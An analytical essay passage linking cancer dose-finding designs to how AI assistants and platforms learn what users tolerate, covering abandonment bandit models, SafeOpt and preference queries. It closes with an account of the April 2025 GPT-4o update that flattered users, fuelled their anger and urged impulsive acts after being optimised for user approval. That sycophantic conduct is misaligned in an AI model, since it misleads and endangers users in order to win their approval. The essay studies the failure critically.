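with all three quantities on a transformed scale. For a 95 percent chance that none of 48 patients receives an unsafe dose, the margin would be about 3.1 standard deviations. This guarantee holds only if the model behind the curves is right.

In the simulations, the first three of 51 patients took the lowest dose. Up to the fifteenth patient, SAFE-T moved each group to the highest permitted dose it had not yet tried. If there was none, it chose the permitted dose whose toxicity was most uncertain. After that it chose among the permitted doses by their likely benefit. At the end, it recommended for each group the dose with the highest utility,

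*U* = 1 − [(*T* ÷ *T*max)^*m* + ((1 − *B*) ÷ (1 − *B*min))^*m*]^(1/*m*),

where *T* is the probability of toxicity, *B* is the probability of benefit, *T*max is the highest acceptable toxicity and *B*min is the lowest acceptable benefit. Investigators choose *m*, which determines how the two are traded off.

For sotorasib, the preferred dose depends on these choices. With response as the benefit, drug-related severe side effects as the toxicity, *m* = 2 and a minimum response rate of 20 percent, the formula favours 240 mg if the highest acceptable rate of severe side effects is below about 71 percent, and 960 mg if it is higher. Using survival as the benefit could change the result.

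Chien and colleagues compared SAFE-T with the 3+3 rule, the CRM and another design that allows for groups, in 18 invented scenarios with two groups of roughly equal size. SAFE-T recommended doses at least as accurately as the best of the others in 16 scenarios. It avoided unsafe doses equally well, although the 3+3 rule was safer in some scenarios. In another simulation, where one group tolerated the drug less well, the 3+3 rule and the CRM gave that group many more unsafe doses than the other group, while SAFE-T kept the rate low in both.

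But investigators must specify the groups before the trial begins. Chien and colleagues acknowledge that SAFE-T cannot find differences that nobody thought to look for, and that dividing patients by many characteristics leaves very small groups. Four yes-or-no characteristics would split 51 patients into 16 groups of about three.

### Using each patient's own metabolism

A 2025 design measures a cause of the differences instead of relying on group labels. *Precision Dose-Finding Design for Phase I Oncology Trials by Integrating Pharmacology Data* starts from the total exposure a dose produces in a given patient,

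exposure = dose ÷ (*V* × *k*),

where *V* reflects how widely the drug spreads through the body and *k* how fast the body removes it. The first 21 patients receive doses in the ordinary way, and their results show how toxicity depends on exposure. Each of the last nine then receives the dose at which their own predicted risk is closest to 30 percent. In one example, three patients remove the drug at the same rate but differ in *V*, and their predicted MTDs are 60, 90 and 120.

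In one scenario, with 1,000 simulated trials, the highest dose would have harmed 67 percent of patients on average. The design gave it only to patients whose metabolism suggested they could tolerate it, and 22 percent of them had a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT). Patients on the lowest dose fared worse, with DLT rates of 32 to 43 percent across the five scenarios, probably because some of them needed a dose lower than any available. The simulated patients also followed the design's own model. With real patients, doctors would need to predict each person's metabolism accurately before the first dose. Even then, the design personalises only the tolerated dose, since it doesn't measure benefit.

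### What is good for a user

An AI system that learns how much a user will tolerate has the same limitation. Suppose a writing assistant can mark problems in a student's essay, suggest new wording or rewrite whole paragraphs. If the student never objects to the rewriting, a search for the highest tolerated setting will choose it. But the student may learn most when the assistant only marks problems. Here, unlike in chemotherapy, there is no reason to expect the highest tolerated setting to work best. Even approval can peak below the highest setting users tolerate, as in trials where users liked moderate strengths of an AI trait best.

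The assistant's designers need a measure of benefit that depends on neither the assistant's output nor the student's reaction to it. For example, a teacher who doesn't know which setting the student used could mark an essay the student wrote unaided. Choosing a measure is difficult because quick and slow measures can disagree. In the sotorasib trial, response and survival tended to be better at 960 mg, but the time before the cancer grew did not. A student's marks for assisted work might similarly rise while their unaided writing got worse. The right measure also depends on the student's aims. Someone who wants to become a writer should be judged on unaided work, but a full rewrite may be enough for someone who only needs to finish a job application. The assistant should therefore ask about the student's goal before it starts adapting.

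One user also provides very little data. Distinguishing a 33 percent success rate from a 25 percent one would take about 500 essays at each of the two settings, or almost 20 years at one essay a week. Only large differences would show up sooner, so designers will be tempted to rely on results from similar users.

Grouping people can help if the groups reflect a real difference in how people respond, as in the SAFE-T simulations, but it misleads if the label is only loosely related to what matters. With data from a million students of the same age, an assistant could calculate a precise average and still know little about what one of them wants. Following the metabolism design, it could make better use of other students' data by learning how the effect of rewriting depends on writing skill, then testing each new student's skill directly. But two students with the same skill can have different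 goals, so the assistant would still need to ask each student about theirs, however much data it had about others.

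## A mathematical case: learning the limit of a user who may leave for good

A drug trial that harms one patient can use the result to choose a safer dose for the next. A platform that adapts to one user may not get another chance, because the user may leave for good if it oversteps. *Learning with Abandonment* (Johari and Schmit, 2018) models this problem mathematically. Under its assumptions, a platform does best to pick one level of intensity for its service at the start and keep it, and gains nothing by raising the intensity gradually. But the level that earns the platform most can drive away half its users at the first step, so a separate limit is needed to protect them.

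### Why gradual escalation gains nothing

In each period the platform picks an intensity *x*, such as the number of notifications it sends. The user has a fixed threshold. If *x* is at or below the threshold, the platform earns a reward *r*(*x*), which normally grows with *x*. If *x* is above it, the user switches off notifications permanently and the platform earns nothing more from them. The platform doesn't know this user's threshold, but it knows *F*(*x*), the share of all users whose threshold is below *x*. It discounts future rewards by a factor γ per period, so if γ is 0.9, a reward in the next period counts for 90 percent of the same reward now.

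A careful platform might be expected to start low and go up for as long as the user stays. Johari and Schmit proved that the best plan is instead to use, in every period, the intensity that maximises

*r*(*x*) × (1 − *F*(*x*)),

which is the reward multiplied by the share of users who would stay. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The intensity should never go down, because a user who has accepted one level will accept it again, and a lower level earns less.
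2. Suppose the best plan goes up at some point, from *y* in one period to *z* in the next. Compare it with moving to *z* one period earlier.
3. If the user's threshold is below *y*, both plans lose the user at once, so the choice between them makes no difference.
4. The choice therefore matters only if the threshold is at least *y*. That is also all the platform would learn by trying *y* first, and by assumption its best move after learning it is *z*. So *z* is already the best move one period earlier.
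5. The same reasoning removes every other increase, leaving a single level.

The formula does not contain γ, so a platform that gives the future a lot of weight drives away as many users as one that gives it very little.

The proof works only if the intensities can be ordered. *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two kinds of reader and two topics, where readers leave after the first article they don't click. The best plan starts with one topic and later switches to the other, because readers who are still clicking are more likely to be the kind who prefer the second. The gain over never switching is tiny, but the example shows that a user's staying can be informative when the options are not just more or less of the same thing.

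### Half the users gone at the first step

Suppose thresholds are uniform between 0 and 1 and the reward equals the intensity. The platform then maximises *x*(1 − *x*), which is highest at 0.5. Half of all users have a lower threshold and leave immediately. With γ at 0.9, some other plans compare as follows:

| Intensity | Average value per user | Users who leave |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 from the start | 2.50 | 50% |
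| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, then 0.5 for good | 2.22 | 50% |
| Up by 0.1 each period until the user leaves | 1.11 | 100% |
| 0.4 from the start | 2.40 | 40% |
| 0.25 from the start | 1.88 | 25% |
| 0.1 from the start | 0.90 | 10% |

Climbing slowly to 0.5 loses the same users as jumping there, only later. This qualifies the lesson, drawn from the 2008 trial, that an assistant should move up one step at a time. Small steps protect a user if going slightly too far does less damage than going much too far, or if it produces a warning. Neither is true in this model, where any overstep loses the user completely.

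Limiting how many users the platform may lose does protect them. If it may lose no more than a quarter, the best intensity is 0.25, and the platform keeps 75 percent of the value it would get without a limit. Because the platform knows how thresholds are distributed, this is the same rule as an overdose cap with an alpha of 0.25. Cutting the loss from 50 to 40 percent of users gives up only 4 percent of the value, but cutting it to 10 percent gives up 64 percent, so companies are likely to resist the limits that would protect users most.

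The optimum does not account for what a departing user loses. A regulator could change that by charging the platform for each departure, but lowering the intensity to 0.25 would require a charge of 5, twice what the average user is worth at the optimum.

Making users' satisfaction the goal does not solve the problem either. In *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences*, Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025) describe a service that maximises the number of recommendations its users like. Users leave after the first one they dislike. Half of the users like category A 95 percent of the time, and the other half like it 10 percent of the time. Both groups like category B about 80 percent of the time. Recommending only B gives the average user 4.0 liked items, while recommending only A gives 9.6. The service therefore does best with A, although it loses 90 percent of the second group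 at the first recommendation. Users in that group average 0.1 liked items, compared with 4.3 if the service recommended only B.

If users knew their limits, asking them would avoid the dilemma. In the uniform example, a platform that set each user's intensity at their limit would earn 5.0 per user, twice the optimum without asking, and nobody would leave. Even if every user named only half their true limit, the platform would earn 2.5 per user.

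### Changing limits and forgiving users

A constant level is also best at the opposite extreme, where each user's threshold is redrawn every period. The platform then risks losing each user again in every period, so it chooses a lower intensity. In the uniform example with γ at 0.9, the best level falls from 0.5 to 0.24. Even at that level, 24 percent of the remaining users leave each period, and only 6 percent are left after ten periods.

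Between these extremes, a threshold may have a fixed part and some random variation. The best plan then generally raises the level over time and is too complicated to calculate. Johari and Schmit showed that a constant level does nearly as well as the best plan if the variation is very small, or if it is so large that the platform learns little from each period.

Gradual learning becomes worthwhile when users sometimes forgive. In this version, when the platform exceeds a user's threshold, the user stays with probability *p* and the platform sees that it went too far. It can then narrow down the threshold by raising the level when the user accepts it and lowering it when they object. If users are very likely to forgive, the best first level is above the constant optimum, because the platform can look for users with high thresholds with little risk of losing the others. If users are unlikely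 to forgive and the platform values the future enough, the best first level is below the constant optimum.

The platform also stops learning before it knows the threshold exactly. Suppose it knows that a user's threshold is between 0.50 and 0.52, and γ is 0.9. Staying at 0.50 is worth 5.0. Testing 0.51 has an even chance of success. If it succeeds, staying there is worth 5.1. If it fails, the platform earns nothing in that period and 4.5 from returning to 0.50. The average is 4.8, so the test isn't worth making even if the user is certain to forgive.

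Johari and Schmit call this partial learning. In their example with a 50 percent chance of forgiveness, the platform never gives a user with a threshold of 0.9 an intensity close to that level. This side effect is useful for users, but it depends on the platform losing money whenever it exceeds a user's threshold.

### Warnings before a user leaves

Real users often signal annoyance before they leave. In *Sequential Choice Bandits with Feedback for Personalizing users' experience*, Rangi, Franceschetti and Tran-Thanh (2021) give each user a budget of patience. Every overstep uses up one unit, and the user leaves when none remains. In one version, the platform sees the result of every action. In the other, users complain about an overstep only some of the time, so the platform must also estimate how much patience they have left.

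With such feedback the best plan is no longer constant, and in simulations the platform earned more with Rangi and colleagues' method than with a constant level, especially when users were patient. They suggest that patient users benefit too, because the platform's actions end up closer to their thresholds. That is doubtful if the threshold is the most a person will put up with, as in another of their examples, where a company pushes employees to work as hard as they will accept. A warning protects a user only if the platform responds by staying well below the limit, but in this model the platform uses it to locate the limit.

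Other models disagree about how to respond to a bad experience. Yang, Liu and Ying (2022), in *Exploration, Exploitation, and Engagement in Multi-Armed Bandits with Abandonment*, studied users who leave temporarily and come back. Their algorithm scores each option as

observed success rate ± margin for uncertainty,

adding the margin if the user liked the last item and subtracting it if not. It therefore experiments more after a success and falls back on well-tested options after a failure. This resembles the rule that a trial should not raise the dose straight after a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT).

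*Managing Customer Churn via Service Mode Control* (Kanoria, Lobel and Lu, 2022) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, a firm can observe a customer's satisfaction and chooses between a safe service with steady results and a risky one with variable results. Customers may leave only while their satisfaction is below a certain level. The firm should choose the safe service for a customer who is barely satisfied, but the risky one for a customer who is slightly dissatisfied, since a lucky result could quickly bring them back above that level. A trial would be most cautious in the second case. An assistant trained to retain users could learn to take risks with people it has just upset, which is one more reason to ban increases after a harm.

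Existing products handle refusals inconsistently. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) examined AI companions and assistants that contact users without being asked. Declining a message can briefly delay the next attempt or permanently change what the system suggests. In one assistant, GAIA, a refusal holds only if the language model follows an instruction not to repeat declined offers. Some companions record the refusal as information about their relationship with the user, who may never see that record. A refusal can work as a stopping rule only if it has a fixed effect that the user can check.

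### Spreading the search over many people

Most cancer trials also keep each patient at one dose level, but they escalate from one group to the next. The theorem assumes that the platform already knows how thresholds are distributed, which a trial has to find out, so it doesn't count against escalating between groups. A platform without that knowledge must also learn from a series of users, and it loses each user whose exact limit it finds.

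Johari and Schmit simulated this kind of learning with 2,000 users. For their most successful strategy, they assumed that the platform could observe the exact thresholds of the first 110 users, as it would by raising the intensity in tiny steps until each of them left. The platform then gave everyone else the level that looked best. With uniform thresholds, that level is about 0.5, which would drive away about 945 of the remaining 1,890 users. Most of the losses therefore come after the learning is over, and a limit that applies only to experiments would not prevent them.

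A platform that wanted to lose at most a quarter of its users could give each new group a slightly higher level than the last, keep each person's level constant, and stop when about a quarter of a group left. It would not need to push anyone to their limit.

Rangi and colleagues' method also explores on a minority of its *N* users, in numbers proportional to *N*^(2/3). If the constant of proportionality were 1, that would be 10,000 people out of a million. But the method estimates the distribution of thresholds only from those who stay long enough for the platform to locate their threshold closely. The search tries levels in ascending order until a user complains, so a sensitive user who doesn't complain suffers more oversteps and is more likely to leave. The estimate may therefore make users look more tolerant than they are. Similarly, leaving out patients who dropped out of a trial because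 of side effects would make the drug look more tolerable than it is.

Training on simulated users first could spare real users some of the early risk, much as animal studies do for drugs. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, trained an assistant on 1,000 simulated people before adapting it to individuals, because early mistakes can be especially damaging to trust. In a study with 34 human participants, satisfaction, trust and comfort rose over several sessions. But the participants were responding to scenarios, so the study could not show how many people would have switched the assistant off in daily life.

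### Harm that nobody can undo

Losing a newsletter subscriber is a mild harm that the user can usually reverse by subscribing again, but an assistant may do permanent damage with a single action, such as sending a message that ends a friendship. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study a system that can either act or do nothing, where acting can cause unlimited loss. They prove that a system that always acts in its first situation, however unfamiliar, can have an infinite expected loss. If every situation is very unfamiliar, no safe way of learning exists and the system should never act.

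A learner can avoid catastrophe by asking a mentor for help. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in general, a learner that doesn't keep consulting a mentor is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn, the learner can consult the mentor less and less often. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to systems that must also perform well, provided that what they learn in one situation carries over to similar ones.

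Their guarantee weakens quickly as situations become more complex. If one number describes a situation, halving the guaranteed average loss takes about 16 times as many rounds. If describing it takes ten numbers, halving the loss takes about 4 million times as many. An assistant that decides whether to send a sensitive message has far more than ten things to consider, so it should expect to keep asking a mentor about such messages indefinitely. The user is the obvious mentor, but can only help if they can foresee the harm.

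### When staying is not a sign of safety

The theorem counts every user who stays as a success, but users may stay, and even approve, while the service harms them. Suppose harm begins at half the intensity that would make a user leave. In the uniform example, the optimum of 0.5 would then harm practically everyone who stayed. The limit of 0.25 would still harm half of all users, and half of those harmed would stay. The platform should therefore limit the share of users it harms, which requires a measure of harm other than departures.

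The assumption that a higher intensity earns more can also fail. Meta (2022) reports that Instagram worked out which notifications changed what users did, then sent substantially fewer with no decline in engagement. In such cases the company can protect users without hurting its business. YouTube also had a commercial reason to be cautious. According to Social Media Today, overwhelmed users often switched off all notifications from YouTube, so it tested withholding a channel's alerts from subscribers who rarely watched that channel.

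Thresholds may also move. If a user's threshold starts at 0.6 and falls by 0.01 a month, a constant intensity of 0.5 will lose that user within a year. Rising thresholds are more worrying. Suppose a user starts with a threshold of 0.3, and each period at a tolerable level raises it by 0.05. A jump to 0.5 would lose this user, but a platform that started at 0.3 and went up by 0.05 each period would reach 0.5 without any objection. Gradual escalation then does benefit the platform, because it wears down the user's resistance. To guard against this, the platform could ask users at the outset what they would never want it to do, and hold to that answer unless they change it unprompted.

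## Exoskeleton users: learning preferences by asking and by cautious trial

An assistant can ask its user about a behaviour before trying it, but researchers running a drug trial mostly can't do the same, because patients don't know how a new drug will affect them. Researchers have used both questions and cautious trials to learn what one person wants. In a study of a robotic exoskeleton, three people each tried 40 walking patterns while software steered away from patterns it predicted they would hate. A stricter method, SafeOpt, can make it very unlikely that any setting it tries is unsafe, but only if engineers know in advance how sharply a person's response can change. Asking avoids much of the risk of trying a behaviour when people can judge it from a description.

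### Forty gaits for each of three people

Wandercraft built the exoskeleton Atalante to help people with paraplegia walk. Its gait can vary in step length, step duration, and how far the pelvis rolls and pitches. *ROIAL* (Li, Tucker and colleagues, 2020) divided these four features into 10, 7, 5 and 5 values, which gives 1,750 possible gaits. Three people without disabilities tried 40 gaits each. The first 30 trained a model of each person's preferences and the last 10 tested it.

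After trying each gait, the wearer rated it very bad, bad, neutral or good. "Very bad" meant that they felt unsafe, or so uncomfortable that they never wanted to repeat it. They could also say whether they preferred the gait to the previous one. The model used these answers to estimate how much the wearer valued every gait and how uncertain each estimate was, assuming that similar gaits have similar value. It then chose the gait whose rating would reveal most about the wearer's preferences, leaving out gaits it predicted would be very bad.

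Most of the labels the model predicted in the test were within one category of the wearer's own. That is a weak standard, because a model that always predicted "neutral" would meet it unless the wearer found the gait very bad. The test also excluded gaits that the model predicted would be very bad, so it could not show whether avoiding them was right.

All three wearers strongly disliked gaits with the least pelvis roll and pitch, but they disagreed about step length and duration. Pelvis pitch seemed to matter more to the one person who had never worn an exoskeleton than to the other two. Three people are too few to show that experience caused the difference. Li and colleagues also warn that the ratings were noisy and may have depended on the order of the gaits.

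### How much risk the exoskeleton study accepted

The software kept a gait in consideration if

estimated worth + λ × uncertainty > the boundary of "very bad".

Li and colleagues set λ to 0.45 in the human trials, so uncertainty counted in a gait's favour. Under the model's bell-curve assumption, this setting allows gaits with up to a 67 percent probability of being very bad. The 25 percent cap on the probability of an overdose used in cancer trials would correspond to a λ of −0.67. The software picked the first gait at random, whereas a drug trial starts with a low dose.

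Li and colleagues argue that stricter methods are too conservative when an occasional bad experience is tolerable. Their gaits were also designed to be dynamically stable, which probably limited the physical danger. But in their simulations, a λ of −0.45, which lowers the highest permitted probability to 33 percent, led to fewer very bad gaits and predicted preferences among the acceptable ones about as well as an unrestricted search. The simulations ran for more than 30 trials, so this caution might have reduced accuracy more with real wearers. Even so, the simulations give little reason to prefer the riskier rule.

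Optimistic rules do become safer with time. *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) proves for a related bandit problem that the number of unsafe choices grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. But unsafe choices are most frequent at the start, so this does little to protect someone who tries 30 gaits.

### SafeOpt: moving outwards from a safe setting

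Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, proposed SafeOpt for cases where even an occasional bad choice is unacceptable. It works as follows:

1. Start with at least one setting known to be safe.
2. For each setting, calculate a range that very probably contains the person's true average response.
3. Add a new setting to the safe set only if the lower end of the range at a setting already in the set, minus the largest drop possible between the two, is still at or above the safety limit.
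4. Among the safe settings that might be the best or might help to enlarge the safe set, test the most uncertain one. Then repeat from step 2.

Suppose a patient rates the comfort of an electrical stimulator from 0 to 10, and the lowest acceptable average is 4. The engineers assume that comfort changes by at most 2 points per milliamp. If the lower bound at 3 milliamps is 7, every setting within

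(7 − 4) ÷ 2 = 1.5 milliamps

is safe, so SafeOpt may go up to 4.5. If tests there give a lower bound of 5, it may go only another 0.5 milliamps. The steps shrink as comfort approaches the limit, as the committee that investigated the Rennes trial wanted dose increases to do.

If the assumptions hold, SafeOpt has a probability, chosen in advance, of never testing a setting below the limit, and it will eventually find a setting nearly as good as the best it can safely reach. If that probability is set at 95 percent, the chance of even one unsafe test in the whole search is at most 5 percent. An overdose cap of 25 percent, by contrast, applies to each dose separately, so a trial that gave 20 patients doses exactly at the cap would produce about five overdoses on average. However, SafeOpt's limit applies to the average response at a setting, so a single test at a "safe" setting can still be unpleasant.

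Sui and colleagues also tested SafeOpt on film recommendations, using existing ratings. SafeOpt used features derived from other people's ratings to measure how similar films were. For one user, it started with *Return of the Jedi*, which the user had rated 5 out of 5, then recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*. All four scored above the safety limit, which was the average of all ratings. A method without a safety limit recommended a film below the limit on its fourth attempt.

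### When the guarantee fails

SafeOpt's safety depends on its assumption about how sharply responses can change. If comfort in the stimulator example can really fall by 3 points per milliamp, it could be as low as 2.5 at 4.5 milliamps, a setting that SafeOpt would treat as safe. Assuming a very steep drop is safer but can stall the search. With an assumed drop of 30 points per milliamp, the first step would be only 0.1 milliamps. The continual reassessment method similarly depended on a guessed curve in the 2008 trial.

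The width of the ranges in step 2 depends on a second assumption, a limit on the overall complexity of the person's response. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues argue in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) that this limit is very hard to derive from what engineers normally know. As far as they know, every implementation of SafeOpt had instead set the ranges by rules of thumb, which voids the guarantee.

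Fiedler and colleagues proposed a version whose safety doesn't depend on the complexity limit but does depend on a limit on how sharply responses change. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that engineers don't know this second limit either, and describes a way to estimate the complexity limit from data. According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), nobody can currently ensure the practical safety of methods of this kind that depend on a numerical complexity limit.

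Even with correct limits, SafeOpt would have two problems. First, it can't cross an unsafe gap, so if 5 to 7 milliamps hurts but 8 would be comfortable and more effective, it will never try 8. That is usually an acceptable loss for the patient. Second, it assumes the person stays the same, so a setting once classed as safe remains in the safe set even if the person later becomes more sensitive.

### From rat data to a patient's grip

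The 2015 paper tested SafeOpt on spinal cord stimulation using recordings from rats with spinal injuries. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) used a successor called StageOpt with a patient paralysed in all four limbs. StageOpt first enlarges the safe set, then searches within it for the best setting. Over ten weeks and 564 trials, it searched for electrode patterns that would help the patient grip.

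The method never chose an unsafe pattern, and after about 400 trials its choices worked better than the physician's best. The safety record is encouraging, but it comes from one person. Even if the trials had been independent, 564 trials without harm would be compatible with a true harm rate of up to 0.5 percent. The method also assumed that the patient's condition stayed constant, so if the patient's grip was recovering during those ten weeks, recovery could explain part of the improvement.

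*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) describes a later clinical experiment in which therapists supervised every trial. They first recorded 132 trials using settings typical of ordinary therapy. The algorithm then recommended 441 of the next 504 settings, and the therapists chose the rest. The algorithm could use only electrode arrangements consistent with clinical experience. These precautions didn't depend on the complexity limit being right.

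### Judging behaviour before it happens

A system can also learn about bad behaviour by describing it. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, developed a method called ReQueST for this purpose. It first learns a model of how the world responds to actions, then uses that model to invent sequences of behaviour. The user marks each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and the system learns to predict those marks before it acts. It invents four kinds of sequence:

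- ones whose marks it is unsure about
- ones it expects the user to like, which can expose a mistaken idea of what is good
- ones it expects the user to find worst
- ones unlike any it has shown before.

In one test, a simulated vehicle had to reach a goal without entering a trap. During training it started far from the trap, so methods that used feedback only on real behaviour never learned that the trap was dangerous. When the vehicle later started near the trap, these methods failed 75 percent of the time. ReQueST used feedback on imagined positions inside the trap, and its vehicle never entered it.

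The users in these tests were computer programs that always knew the right answer, so the results don't show how well people judge imagined behaviour. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that the most informative sequences can be so unrealistic that a person would struggle to understand them. Asking also doesn't remove all the risk, because the system may encounter unsafe situations while it learns how the world works. It can reduce that risk by learning from safe demonstrations or records of past failures.

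### Ten questions about dinner

*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) tested a quicker form of asking on real people. Its method, UserAlign, generates 20 written answers or 40 images for a request, then finds the user's favourite by asking them to compare pairs. If someone prefers a spicy bean stew to mild chicken, UserAlign discards every combination of tastes that would have made them prefer the chicken. It then asks them to compare the current favourite with the option that could beat it by the most under the tastes still possible.

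After tests with simulated users, the researchers recruited 960 people online. One group acted out a described character, and a second group of equal size followed their own preferences. At the end, participants compared the method's choice with the language or image model's default answer. The table shows how often the second group preferred the method's choice.

| Task and method | After 5 questions | After 10 questions | After 20 questions |
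|---|---|---|---|
| Food, UserAlign | 79.2% | 85.8% | Not tested |
| Food, random pairs | 73.3% | 76.7% | Not tested |
| Images, UserAlign | Not tested | 79.8% | 82.4% |
| Images, random pairs | Not tested | 78.3% | 79.2% |

An answer picked from the pool without any questions won 43.8 percent of the time for food and 42.3 percent for images, so most of the gain came simply from asking questions. UserAlign's advantage over random pairs is less certain, because each of these figures is based on 120 sessions. For food after ten questions, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1 percentage point in favour of random pairs to 19 in favour of UserAlign.

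UserAlign needs few questions partly because it treats every answer as correct. If each answer has a 95 percent chance of matching a person's real tastes, there is only a 60 percent chance that all ten answers do, and one wrong answer can rule out those tastes. Pădurean and colleagues consider the assumption realistic for short sessions in which people know what they want. Ten comparisons are also a lot of work for one dinner suggestion, as the user may have to read most of the pool. The participants judged only descriptions of meals, so the win rates don't show whether they would have enjoyed the food.

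### Using other people's answers

Sharing information between users could reduce the number of questions. In one common approach, a system learns from everyone's choices which features of an answer matter, such as length or bluntness, and learns separately how much weight each user gives them. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) proves that this is efficient only if users are diverse enough that their weights vary in every direction that could change which answer is best for someone. A simple learner's total regret then stays below a fixed limit however long it runs, whereas without that diversity, regret keeps growing for every learner in the class Kang studied.

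A company with a million similar users could therefore learn less about what matters to people than one with far fewer but more varied users. Kang also notes that the experimental evidence is mixed, and some studies find that models without personalisation do as well or better.

It is safer for an assistant to share features across users than to share weights. Other people's choices can help it recognise a blunt answer, but they don't show that this user wants one. The assistant should learn how much weight a user gives to bluntness mainly from that user.

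A system can also make better use of one person's earlier answers. *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses automatic scores for qualities such as accuracy and clarity to work out which trade-offs a user has already settled. If a programmer has repeatedly refused to give up clarity for a small gain in accuracy, the method avoids asking about that trade-off again. Unlike the models Kang studied, it doesn't combine information from different users.

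### What people can judge in advance

When harms are rare and grave, an assistant's biggest advantage over a drug trial is that it can ask the user about them. Testing for such harms can cause them, but a user can say in a few seconds that the assistant must never disclose their diagnosis to an employer.

Patients in a drug trial can tell investigators how much nausea they would accept for a better chance of recovery, but they can't say which dose will cause it. Similarly, users can describe what they want but often can't predict how a behaviour will affect them. Someone who says they don't want to become dependent on an assistant may have no idea which settings would cause dependence, so the designers still have to measure that.

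People can also be wrong about their own reactions. Someone who has never worn an exoskeleton can hardly say how much pelvis pitch they would like. A student may ask for harsh criticism and then be too discouraged to write, while another may dread it and later find it useful. Accepting a mistaken no makes the user miss a benefit, but accepting a mistaken yes can harm them. The assistant should therefore treat a no as binding until the user changes it, and a yes as permission for one mild trial that the user can easily reverse. In SafeOpt's terms, the yes suggests a starting point, and the assistant still has to find out how far from it the user is comfortable going.

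Questions can do harm too. By design, ReQueST shows users the behaviour it predicts they will find worst. That is harmless when the user is a program, but an assistant that worked this way might ask a recently bereaved person to rate an imagined message from the person who died. Designers should let users choose which sensitive subjects the assistant may ask about. They should also offer "neither" as an answer, because a forced choice between two options can make an unwanted behaviour look like a preference. Wording and order also affect people's answers, as they may have in the exoskeleton ratings.

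Finally, people may ask for things they wouldn't want after more thought. When Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose a response style, most ended up with a sycophantic one. An assistant could explain the likely consequences before asking, and ask again later, when the user isn't in the middle of a task. The later answer isn't automatically better, because months of use may have changed what the person wants. If the two answers conflict, the assistant should keep to the more cautious one and show the user both.

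## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: user approval as the measure of success

If people enjoy a behaviour that harms them, a system that learns from their ratings will do more of it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, after a small group of users had tried the new version and liked it. The update flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. Much as in a drug trial, the company had run laboratory tests and tried the update on a small group before wider use. But it judged that group's experience by their approval, which this kind of harm tends to raise.

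### From launch to rollback

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models by scoring their responses with several reward signals and making high-scoring responses more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The April update combined changes involving memory, user feedback and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

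The combined model generally did well in offline tests, which score its responses to prepared prompts. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which compares results between users given different versions. The few users who got the new version seemed to like it. They were also more likely to come back daily, according to employees interviewed for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

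OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Many immediately complained that its flattery was absurd. When one user mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

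The previous version was sycophantic too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept it because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier ones. They found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in this period. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases don't establish how often ChatGPT caused a crisis, or which version was responsible, but they show why going back one version may not be enough. Under the 3+3 rule, investigators also go back to the dose just below the one that failed, but they have already checked patients at that dose for the same side effects. OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a sycophancy test for either version.

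### An endpoint that rises with the harm

A larger A/B test would not have solved the problem. Suppose 52 percent of people prefer a flattering version that serves them worse. A test with 100 people would favour that version about 62 percent of the time, and a test with 10,000 would favour it almost every time. More data helps when an endpoint is noisy, but here it would make the wrong decision more likely.

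A company that measures success by user approval will strengthen a harmful behaviour right after it does harm, whenever users enjoy that behaviour. A coherent trial design forbids raising the dose right after a harm. In the Rennes drug trial, nobody had tested the volunteers' thinking or behaviour, but the injuries eventually put people in hospital. A user who enjoys being flattered may never report a problem, so the company may not learn of the harm.

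The lack of a sycophancy test is more to blame than OpenAI's decision to combine several changes. Two drugs that are safe separately can be dangerous together, so a trial must test the combination, and OpenAI did test the combined model. But none of its launch tests measured sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

### Testers without a veto

Before each launch, OpenAI's expert testers talk to the new model. Some said this one felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and prolong conversations, and set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. In both accounts, the good ratings outweighed the testers' concerns.

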